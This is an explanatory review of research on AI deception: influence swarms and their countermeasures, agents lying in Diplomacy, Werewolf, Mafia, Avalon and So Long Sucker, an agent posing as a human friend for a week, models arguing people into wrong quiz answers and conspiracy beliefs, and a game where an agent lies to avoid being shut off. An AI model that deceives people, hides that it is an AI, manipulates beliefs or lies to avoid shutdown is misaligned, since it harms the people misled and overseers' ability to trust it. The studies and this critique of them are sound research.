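Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defence to stop swarms completely, and aim instead to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover. They first propose that platforms search continuously for suspicious coordination, with outside audits, instead of judging whether each post is true. Meta already follows this principle when it removes networks of accounts for working together under false identities, whatever they post.

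The operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation would have been easy to find, because their posts resembled each other far more than ordinary users' posts did and they overlapped about three times as much in what they re-shared. But their goal gave them no reason to hide, and a swarm that varied its wording and timing would be harder to detect. Stricter detectors would also flag more innocent people, because real protest movements can appear suddenly and repeat the same slogans. Simulations could help by generating new tactics to train detectors on before anyone tries those tactics on a real platform.

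Better proof that a person is behind each account would address synthetic consensus more directly, because readers would know how many people they were hearing from. However, millions of people lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously. They also propose optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, though a swarm could abuse the reporting system to get its opponents labelled.

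They are most wary of their own suggestion to answer swarms with defensive agents that post clearly labelled corrections. A government could use the same tools to drown out its critics, and too many corrections would crowd out human conversation. They would allow such agents only under independent oversight, and only where someone has verified manipulation.

Other proposals aim to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could stop paying for engagement that comes from fake accounts and publish audited figures on bot traffic, and governments could act against the companies that sell manipulation. IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts, whatever its purpose, shows that this market can supply agents with identities in bulk. Schroeder and colleagues also want an international network of "AI Influence Observatories" to verify and publish incidents, and they want independent researchers to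 have access to platform data. To measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, those researchers would need to know who saw its posts and how their later beliefs compared with those of similar people who did not see them.

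## Can agents deceive people in group games?

Deception is easier to measure in group games than in real influence operations, where nobody knows how many readers believed the personas. Players have to vote, choose allies or name a suspect, so researchers can count their mistakes. Players also know that others may lie, so these games test how well agents deceive groups that have been warned.

An agent in a group game may hide its role or plans, as any player might, and it may also pretend to be a person. People may see at once which player is a machine without knowing whether it is mafia.

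### CICERO and Diplomacy

Meta's CICERO was the first agent to reach human level in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers just before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. Players need one another's support to gain territory, but no promise is binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered CICERO anonymously in 40 games of an online league. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Gizmodo reported that Meta's researchers saw no messages during the games suggesting that anyone suspected a machine.

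A planner separate from CICERO's language model chose its moves, after predicting what the other players would do based on the board and the conversation. The language model, trained on 12.9 million messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan. Partly for the sake of honesty, Bakhtin and colleagues gave it the moves that CICERO actually intended to make that turn. CICERO could still mislead people. Filters removed messages that would hurt its position, such as one that told a player which territory CICERO was about to attack. The planner also revised its plan after every message, so CICERO could make a promise that matched its plan and then break it.

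In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of CICERO's success came from talking. They ran 24 games, with 27,665 messages, in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO and knew that a program was taking part. CICERO won 20 of the games, though its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. It also held more territory than people who played the same country. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres (the regions that count as points), while people finished with 1.0.

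Talking contributed little to this. In 180 more games among copies of CICERO, three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old human games. Players with the most effective type of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, and the true benefit could be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

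To measure persuasion in the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the talks. A program then extracted the moves mentioned in each message, and the researchers compared them with the final orders. Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden. If Germany had planned a different move but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees and then attacks England in Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

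| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO has difficulty with both deception and persuasion. The figures for broken commitments are weak evidence about its ability to deceive, because Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to be honest. The measure is also crude, because about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were false alarms, and the program missed lies that did not concern a particular move.

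The persuasion figures are more informative, but people may have ignored CICERO because they recognised it. By the end of a game they could identify it fairly reliably (an F1 score of 0.81). They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions had little to do with actual lying. Recipients caught five of the 45 deliberate lies people told one another, and would have caught about three by marking the same number of messages at random.

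The way CICERO wrote may have been the problem. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that it mostly repeated "things a Diplomacy player has said before", according to Lee in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*. About 5.3% of people's messages to CICERO were deliberate lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other.

A program can beat people in such games through its moves alone, without talking. MIT News reported that DeepRole consistently did better than people in more than 4,000 rounds of Avalon.

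### A trained werewolf among six people

Talk matters more in Werewolf, which has no armies to manoeuvre. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, built an agent for a seven-player version with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. They wanted to correct language models' tendency to act from habit even when they reason well. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 always concluded that it should choose at random, but still chose rock too often.

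Their agent therefore split the work between two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted what had been said into facts, probable truths and probable deceptions, and guessed each player's role. It then proposed three different actions, such as three possible speeches, and a much smaller network chose one. Xu and colleagues trained only the small network, using reinforcement learning against its earlier versions and other agents with fixed styles of play. In one game, the agent was a wolf and spoke last before the vote. Since nobody could contradict it, it claimed to be the seer and accused an innocent player.

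For the main test with people, Xu and colleagues recruited 20 teams of seven. Each team played ten games among themselves, ten with the trained agent in place of one person, and ten with an ordinary agent that had no trained network. The results below are for one player at a table with six people, and each figure is based on 100 games.

| Player | Wins as a wolf | Wins on the village side |
|---|---|---|
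| Trained agent | 67% | 36% |
| Ordinary agent | 54% | 29% |
| Person | 66% | 38% |

People played the same role under the same rules, so this experiment has a proper human control. The trained agent matched them, but with 100 games, the true difference when playing as a wolf could be about 13 points either way.

It is less clear how much of this was deception. The agent's fellow wolf was always a person, who did part of the lying, and even the ordinary agent's side won more than half the time. In a separate test among agents, Xu and colleagues took choices away from the trained network in stages. The wolves' win rate fell from 70% to 66% when the network no longer chose what they said, and to 61% when it no longer chose their votes and victims either. Better speech may therefore explain almost half of the gain from training, though these small differences could be partly due to chance.

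The people also knew which player was the agent, so it had only its role to hide.

### An agent that decides when to speak

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of Mafia in which the agent also had to hide that it was an AI. The 64 participants knew that one player in each game was an AI, but not which one. Players talked in an open chat without turns, where saying too much or too little can attract suspicion.

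The agent called a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first to decide whether to speak or wait and then, if it chose to speak, to write the message. The first prompt included encouragement to speak up if the agent had sent less than its share of the messages, or an instruction to listen if it had sent more. The second prompt included an instruction to keep the message short and casual. The harness then delayed the message by about one second per word to imitate typing.

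The agent's timing was close to people's, which probably helped it, since groups tended to vote out whoever talked most. Its wording was less convincing. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

After the games, 59.6% of the participants correctly identified the agent, while a random guess would have been right only about one time in seven. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people struggled to detect it. The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander. But 21 games is a small sample, and if the roles were random, the agent was mafia in only five or six of them.

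### Are agents harder to detect than people?

In 2026, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether agents deceive better than people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people, which other researchers had recorded earlier. They removed the roles from the transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to name each game's two mafia players. They tested it separately on the transcript up to the first day, the second day and so on, for a total of 198 transcripts.

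| | Games among agents | Games among people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia player correct | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| By random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both correct | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| By random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that agents are better than people at this kind of deception. The first gap is 6.4 percentage points, and 2.5 of those points come from the agent games having slightly more players, which makes guessing harder. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance even if all 198 transcripts were independent, and they aren't, because each game appears several times. The order also reverses by the fourth day, when the detector found at least one mafia player in seven of nine agent games and five of eight human games.

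The transcripts also differed in length. The agents' messages averaged 110 words and the people's six, so a typical game ran to about 29,500 words among agents and about 430 among people. Kao and colleagues considered whether the longer transcripts had confused the detector, but rejected this explanation because the detector did better on later days, when it had more to read. But later transcripts also contain more votes and more night-time victims, who are certainly innocent. Just ruling out the victims would raise a guesser's chance of naming at least one mafia player from 38% on the first day to 46% on the third. The detector's accuracy could therefore rise with time even if long messages confused it.

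More importantly, none of these agents deceived a person. The players around them were other agents, and the judge was a language model.

### Agents on Avalon's evil side

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, addresses the question more directly. People played a purpose-built online version of Avalon in which the evil team was two people, two agents, or one of each, with the conditions in random order. The abstract reports that evil teams with agents "grossly underperform" all-human ones, but gives no win rates or number of games.

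The mixed teams of one person and one agent did especially badly. This suggests that the two failed to work together, perhaps because they could not agree on a story or on who should sabotage a mission. If the only problem were that agents lie poorly, teams of two agents should have done worse than the mixed teams.

Agents can play some parts of Avalon well. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2026), an agent won 67% of its games against people, and they rated it more highly than their human teammates. A separate probability model estimated each player's role, while the language model handled the conversation. This is evidence that agents can work out who is deceiving them, but that skill may not make them good at deceiving.

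### One person against three agents

Many more games come from So Long Sucker, which four game theorists, including John Nash, designed in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles, capture piles and may give chips to one another, and the last player left wins. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published web page, reports on games played in January and February 2026, first among agents and then between agents and members of the public.

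In the 146 games among agents, manipulation seemed to help agents win. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games but 70% of the longest, while GPT-OSS 120B fell from 67% to 20%. Gemini's usual trick was to offer to hold another player's chips in an "alliance bank", promise to return them later, and then declare the bank closed. But the win rates for the longest games are all multiples of 10%, so they could come from as few as ten games.

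In 16 games against copies of itself, Gemini never mentioned the bank, and the players agreed to take turns. The experimenters infer that it exploits only weaker opponents. It may instead have gone along with the other players, who were all proposing the same fair arrangement.

GPT-OSS never used the tool for writing private thoughts, and the experimenters describe its broken promises as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made without regard for the truth. The unused tool is poor evidence of this, because a model can keep track of the truth without using it.

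People then played 605 complete games, each against three agents, and won 535 (88.4%). If all four players were equally good, the expected win rate would be 25%. The experimenters conclude that AI deception works on AI but not yet on people.

Their other figures suggest a different explanation, that people could let the agents weaken one another without having to see through a lie. When an agent captured a pile, it attacked another agent 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen at random, because two of its three opponents were agents. The agents also used the phrase "alliance bank" only seven times in the games against people, so the trick that had worked on other agents was hardly tried.

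Gemini won 70% of the longest games but only 3.7% of games against people. This apparent drop is also partly due to three agents sharing the 11.6% of games that people lost, which left an average agent with 3.9%.

The experimenters counted 1,245 "gaslighting" phrases used against people, but 1,000 of these were "as promised", which an honest player might also say. They suggest that Qwen3 32B, the most successful agent at 9.4%, survived because people ignored it. It received 3.9% of people's attacks, while Kimi K2 received 51.1%. But in the games for which the page lists the teams, Qwen filled about 6% of the agents' seats and Kimi about 55%, so people seem to have attacked each roughly in proportion to how often they met it.

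Only about 10% of the sessions ended in a completed game, so people who were losing may have left early. The experimenters reply that people had already been knocked out in just 0.7% of the games they abandoned. This doesn't rule that out, because 98% of those games ended before anyone had been knocked out, and a player can be losing long before then. The page also has inconsistent totals, with both 6,047 and 5,746 sessions, and both 605 and 607 games with people. It lists 698 games altogether, although 146 and 605 add up to 751.

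Correcting for these problems could not plausibly reduce people's 88% win rate to a narrow majority. People clearly beat these agents, most of which were small or cheap models, but we can't tell from the games how much of that was due to failed deception. The evidence that mixed teams of agents are harder to beat is even weaker, because the hardest team played only five games and people won three of them.

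### Children and their doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could pass as human in a game with middle-school children at a summer camp. In the game, DoppelBot, three children chatted under code names with three agents, each impersonating one of the children. After every 100 seconds of chat, the children voted on whom to remove.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and had some personal details about the child they were copying. For each new message, an agent decided whether to respond and, if so, drafted a reply and rewrote it in the style of that child's earlier messages. On the second day, the children also filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which made the agents' messages measurably more like the children's. One child was surprised that an agent had copied the exact number of extra letters in the child's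 spelling of "Lebron".

The children still identified the agents well. They voted against an agent 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, although the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). A random vote against one of the other five players would be right 60% of the time, and each child could easily recognise the agent that was claiming to be them. It may therefore be more surprising that about one in five votes on the first day went against a real classmate.

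By the second day, the children relied more on things the agents could not know, and messages of this kind rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the chat. One child asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the agent said six, though every child knew that only three players were human. The children also coordinated their votes more often. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without time pressure did slightly better than the children, scoring about 92% on both days.

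The children knew that exactly half of the players were machines, which made them far more suspicious than people usually are online. Because they shared a room, they could also use a test that would not work among strangers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments differ in who judged the agent and who played beside it.

| Experiment | Judge | Other players | Agent compared with a person |
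|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | People in the game | People | About equal |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | People in the game | People | About equal, in few games |
| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, from transcripts | Copies of the same model | Slightly harder to identify |
| *Secret Robot* | People in the game | People, sometimes with a second agent | Much worse |
| *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* | One person in the game | Two other agents | No person played the agent's part |

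An agent's success at deceiving a group may depend most on who the other players are. Kao and colleagues' mafia agents only had to sound like the innocent players around them, which was easy because those ran on GPT-4o too. An agent among people has to sound like a person, or the others may mistake its odd manner for guilt, even if it lies skillfully. This would help explain why Xu and colleagues' agent did so well. Everyone knew which player it was, so its manner gave no clue to its role. Researchers could test this by revealing which player is the agent in half of the games and comparing how often people vote against it.

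Judges also differ in what they can do. GPT-4-Turbo could only read, whereas people in a game can ask questions, compare private conversations and set traps, as the children did. But people who face hundreds of long messages probably would not read every word, as a detector does.

The human standard also varies between studies. Kao and colleagues' human players were online crowd workers who wrote about six words at a time, and 16 of the 44 recorded games had to be discarded because players failed to vote or had technical problems. Beating these players at deception is easier than beating the ones Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited from Diplomacy forums.

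How much deception a win requires depends on the game's rules. In Werewolf, the wolves kill someone every night whether or not anyone believes them, and in Xu and colleagues' games they won more than half the time with any kind of player. Evil players in Avalon cannot remove anyone, so they have to win enough trust to join missions, and they must usually coordinate with a partner without being noticed. In So Long Sucker, an agent can lose by playing its chips badly even if nobody detects its lies. Bauer's agents won less often than humans as ordinary fascists in Secret Hitler, but their opponents were programs that ignored what the agents said.

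Most of these researchers counted wins or correct guesses. To separate the effect of deception from the rest of the game, they would have to ask human players before and after each discussion whom they suspect, as Mirakhor did with models.

The models are also old. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Eckhaus and colleagues an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Kao and colleagues GPT-4o. All the games with people took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which did far better at Clocktower than a model released only months earlier. The failures against people may therefore be out of date. But Astra played Clocktower against other models, and the So Long Sucker games show that success against models can reveal little about success against people.

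## Can an agent deceive one person who suspects nothing?

Unlike the players in those group games, most fraud victims don't know that somebody might be lying to them, and they are usually alone with the deceiver. Two experiments come close to this situation. One measured how far people trust an agent posing as a human, and the other measured how often a model can talk people into wrong answers.

### A week of messages

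In romance-baiting, a stranger befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months and then recommends a fake investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run this fraud on a large scale, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom had been forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust by text message. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

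All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated fraud, and they said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. People also seem to have run a Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026. Its members used ChatGPT while posing as romantic partners, investment experts and police, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026).

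To find out whether an agent could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one an agent, for seven days. They told the participants that both partners were people and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and calls, pictures and links were forbidden.

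Both the human partners and the agent had a persona and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. The human partners therefore serve as a control. They also misled the participants about their purpose, but only the agent had to pass for human as well.

The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o writing summaries. Each morning its harness built a new prompt from the persona, the day's plan, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. This memory is simpler than Smallville's, which scored every event separately. The harness also delayed the replies and made them less polished so they looked hand-typed. After a long silence, it restarted the conversation, but only if a model predicted that the participant would welcome it.

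At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on several standard questionnaires about trust. They trusted the agent more overall (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner had also asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, or about 10 people against 4. Gressel and colleagues published the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 with the same results.

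Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked whether the agent was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. At times the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. In a game, other players might have challenged such a slip, but these participants had agreed to keep the study confidential, so they had nobody to discuss it with.

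### Was it good at lying or good at listening?

The evidence about the apps is weaker than it looks. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report a test. Every participant dealt with both partners, so only those who installed one app but not the other help show whether the partner mattered. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, then six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the partner made no difference. The figure rises to 7% if just one of the four refused the agent, and to 18% if all four did.

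The requests also differed. The agent recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier and said it had helped a friend improve. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, using a different pretext. Some people may have preferred a productivity app, or found it harder to refuse a favour for a friend.

Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 withdrew for lack of time or interest. Those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would. If all 10 had stayed and ignored both requests, the success rates would have fallen to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human partner.

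The human partners were a modest standard of comparison, since they were university staff with six hours' training who chatted as part of their jobs. A professional scammer has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. If just a few partners chatted with all 22 participants, one dull partner could also have lowered several ratings.

The finding about trust is better supported, but it may have little to do with lying. The agent's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). These questionnaires covered, for example, whether the partner would want to listen and whether talking to them made the participant feel less lonely. The evidence was weaker for reliability (p = 0.076), which includes whether the partner would keep a promise and is closer to whether people believed what the partner told them.

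Participants described the agent as a good listener and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. It was available all day and responded with interest to everything, while the human partners had limited time and interest. An equally attentive agent that admitted to being an AI might have earned much of the same trust. The study didn't include such an agent, so it can't show how much the false identity contributed.

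That changes what the experiment shows about the agent's abilities. The agent's main lie was that it was human, and participants rarely challenged that claim. The result is still not harmless, because a scammer can exploit trust however it arises.

Participants could have identified the AI if they had been looking for one. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew all along. That could explain why the answer seemed obvious after the reveal, but not why participants got it right. If all 22 had guessed at random, 20 or more would have been right only about once in 16,500 attempts. The message that revealed the deception did describe the AI as "designed to build trust", which may have pointed people towards the friendlier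 partner. Even so, the clues were probably there all week, and participants had no reason to look for them.

Technical safeguards did no better. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's prompt and asked each one, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None disclosed it in 300 attempts. They also tested three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged between 2% and 19% of them, but every flag was for a harmless remark. One filter caught 98% of tax scams, which contain threats and demands, but the early stages of romance-baiting contain mostly kindness, so a filter that judges single messages has nothing harmful to detect.

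### Wrong answers in a quiz

The messaging study measured whether people trusted a liar, but not whether they came to believe any falsehood other than the one about its identity. A quiz can measure this directly because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz: 180 alone, 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 while chatting with another participant. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the chat partner to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

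Both sides had a financial incentive. The 50 most persuasive people earned a £10 bonus on top of their £5 fee, and so did the most accurate quiz-takers. But only about one in seven human persuaders, and one in fourteen quiz-takers who had a persuader, received a bonus.

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. The true difference is probably between 6 and 15 points. These figures include people who would have been wrong anyway, and a third of the question pool concerned future events such as the weather, where the persuaders did not know the answer either. The remaining questions give a clearer picture of deception:

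| | Chose the wrong answer | Accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | about 19 points lower |
| Human persuaders | 28.2% | about 9 points lower |

People who took the quiz alone answered incorrectly about a fifth of the time. On balance, Claude misled roughly a quarter of those who would have answered correctly, and human persuaders misled about a ninth.

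In one exchange, Claude told a quiz-taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour rather than the Beagle, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Claude wrote about five times as many words as people did and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". This may partly explain its success. But in a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often and misled people less. There, 34.7% chose the wrong answer on the same kinds of question.

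These quiz-takers had some reason for suspicion, because the researchers had told them that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The warning was mild, since unhelpful advice could simply come from ignorance. After the quiz, 91% of those who had chatted with Claude correctly said that it was an AI. Claude misled people who mostly recognised it as a machine, whereas the agent in the messaging study depended on a false identity.

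Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its advantage shrank by about one point per question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz-takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). People who caught a human persuader in the same way hardly changed how often they followed later advice. People seem to learn from experience to distrust a model, at least when they sometimes know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

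### Later experiments

Several experiments from 2026 help to explain these results, although none repeats the quiz exactly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people find hard, so that participants could not easily notice bad advice. Each participant discussed five questions with an assistant. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers, but only 21% if they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, people trusted the wrong assistant no less than one that had always been right. A general warning is evidently not enough, since the consent form had mentioned that the study required some deception.

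*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the lies themselves matter. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. They learned only afterwards that the model might have misled them.

A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. The standard version was nearly as effective at promoting the theory (11.9 points). But when its prompt also required accurate arguments, the effect fell to 4.6 points, and the share of its factual claims that were plainly false fell from about 23% to 6%. Unless the instruction also made the model argue less forcefully, falsehoods probably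 accounted for more than half of the standard version's effect. The rest may have come from equivocation, such as supporting a false theory with carefully chosen facts.

The false beliefs were easy to correct. When a second conversation in the first experiment exposed the model's false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers provided this correction, as they did the feedback in the quiz, and a fraudster would not.

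These results mostly concern older models. Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Its refusals suggest that it is unwilling to deceive, but they don't show how persuasive its lies would be without its safeguards.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an agent had a hidden incentive to steer people who came to it for everyday advice. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these averages include movement in either direction and conversations in which the agent was not manipulative, so they don't measure how well the steering worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people, counts a model's manipulative tactics separately from their effects. It compares people who talked to the model with people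 who only read information cards, the kind of baseline the messaging study lacked.

AI systems are also getting better at persuading people without deception. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they were more persuasive than champion debaters, even when the human experts could earn £1,000 bonuses. Coached experts matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length, so much of its advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. The agent in the messaging study sent short, delayed messages, so it must have won people over in another way, probably through its constant attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models outperformed people in some studies but not in others, and that context explained much of the variation.

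### What an unsuspecting person lacks

The people in these experiments had little warning and no timely way to learn the truth, except where Jones and colleagues provided it.

| Experiment | What people knew beforehand | When they learned the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | That both partners were people (false) | After seven days |
| Liu and colleagues | That the partner might be an AI and might not help | After the quiz |
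| Costello and colleagues | Nothing about being misled | After the conversation |
| Jones and colleagues | That the study involved some deception | After each question, or only at the end |

A warning changes how people interpret the same evidence. Suppose an agent is ten times as likely as a person to send an oddly perfect reply. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a new friend is an agent should raise that to only 9% after seeing such a reply. Someone who knows that one of two friends is an agent starts at 50% for each, and should raise that to 91% for the friend who sent the reply. This may be why participants in the messaging study overlooked clues all week, then used them as soon as they heard that one partner was an AI.

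Doubt also has a price, because asking a friend to prove that they are human could spoil the friendship. Checking is worthwhile only if

p × L > c

where *p* is the chance of deception, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of checking. In the messaging study, *L* was close to zero, since the worst that could happen was an unwanted app. The victim of a real fraud may lose their savings, but doesn't check because *p* seems negligible. Liu and colleagues' quiz-takers did have something to gain from doubt, though only a small chance of £10. Clara, in the seven-player Mafia game, has every reason to be suspicious. From its point of view, each of the other players has a one-in-three chance of being mafia, and nobody takes offence at an accusation.

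In the messaging study and the quiz, there was also no one arguing against the agents. By contrast, a student had warned the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code, and the Reddit posters who received AI comments could at least read other replies.

An agent that can deceive an unsuspecting person may therefore fail against an opponent. Opponents expect lies, look for contradictions and ask questions designed to expose them, as the child did by asking the agents what colour the wall was. Researchers could test how much an agent's success depends on people suspecting nothing by telling half the participants in a messaging study at the outset that one partner might be an AI.

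Agreeableness can handicap a model in mafia, where it has to accuse others and defend a false story, but it is the main source of trust in a friendly conversation. Similarly, Bauer's agents did far better at Secret Hitler in the agreeable role of Hitler than as ordinary fascists.

For the same reason, people's easy victories over agents in a game such as So Long Sucker are weak evidence that people are safe from fraud. The agent that won more trust than its human rivals ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both far weaker than the models now available.

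## Can an agent deceive one person who expects to be lied to?

Warning people that an agent may lie helps them spot the liar less than one might expect. Candussio and colleagues had visitors to an Italian science festival play a game called RogueAI. Each player questioned two agents, knowing that exactly one was allowed to lie, and then shut off the one they suspected. Players chose the right agent in 235 of the 415 sessions completed over three days, or 56.6%, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

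### Four questions each

A session opens with a short case file. In one of the three cases, someone has used a festival's email account to insult the organisers, and the suspects are two chatbots that handle the festival's communications. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent sees the other's answers. Both agents run on GPT-4.1 and are told in their prompts that the one judged guilty will be permanently shut off. The innocent agent must always tell the truth, while the guilty one may lie if that helps it survive.

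An innocent agent can also look suspicious. In a case about stolen bank passwords, the innocent agent was switched off at the time of the theft, but its prompt describes this as embarrassing and instructs it to mention the shutdown only if the player asks about that hour. In a third case, both agents claim to be a superhero called Sentinel. Players caught the impostor in 46.7% of the Sentinel games, compared with 55.4% for the bank case and 59.9% for the email case, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

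With 415 sessions, the standard error of the overall success rate is

√(0.566 × 0.434 / 415) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 61%. Players did beat chance, but only slightly. The result is about what one would see if 13% of them had known the answer and everyone else had guessed.

This calculation assumes that each of the 415 sessions had a different player. But visitors shared a computer, the game kept no record of who they were, and anyone could replay a case with the roles reassigned. If some people played several times, the margin of error is wider. Repeat players may also have raised the success rate, because the game reveals the liar at the end and lets the player reread the conversation. Someone who has already seen the innocent agent's alibi can recognise it the next time, so first-time players may have done worse than 56.6%.

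### Are people any better at catching each other?

RogueAI had no human liar for comparison. The usual benchmark is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or aids such as a polygraph. They were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

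That 54% is for judging one statement at a time, whereas RogueAI's players had to pick the liar out of a pair. Suppose a player judges each agent separately and does as well as the people in those studies. The player will suspect the guilty agent with probability 0.47 and the innocent one with probability 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, and will guess after suspecting both or neither. The chance of shutting off the right agent is then

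0.47 × 0.61 + ½ × (0.47 × 0.39 + 0.53 × 0.61) = 0.54

Under standard assumptions, a player who compared how suspicious the two agents seemed would do slightly better, at about 56%. So GPT-4.1 was roughly as hard to catch as an ordinary human liar, though the comparison is loose because many people in the older studies could see or hear the speaker.

RogueAI's players also could not make the common mistake of believing everyone, because the game ruled out judging both agents honest. Outside a game, a person can believe everything. The 54% figure assumes an even mix of truths and lies, an assumption that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If a speaker told only lies, the same judges would be right only 47% of the time.

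### What the players missed

Guilty agents worded their answers differently from innocent ones. They asked the player 0.36 questions per answer, compared with 0.12 for innocent agents. They used a hedge such as "perhaps" or "probably" in 30% of their answers, compared with 17%, and their answers were about four words shorter. Candussio and colleagues used these cues in a logistic regression, which gives each cue a weight, and identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of sessions. They conclude that players paid attention to the agents' claims but overlooked their wording.

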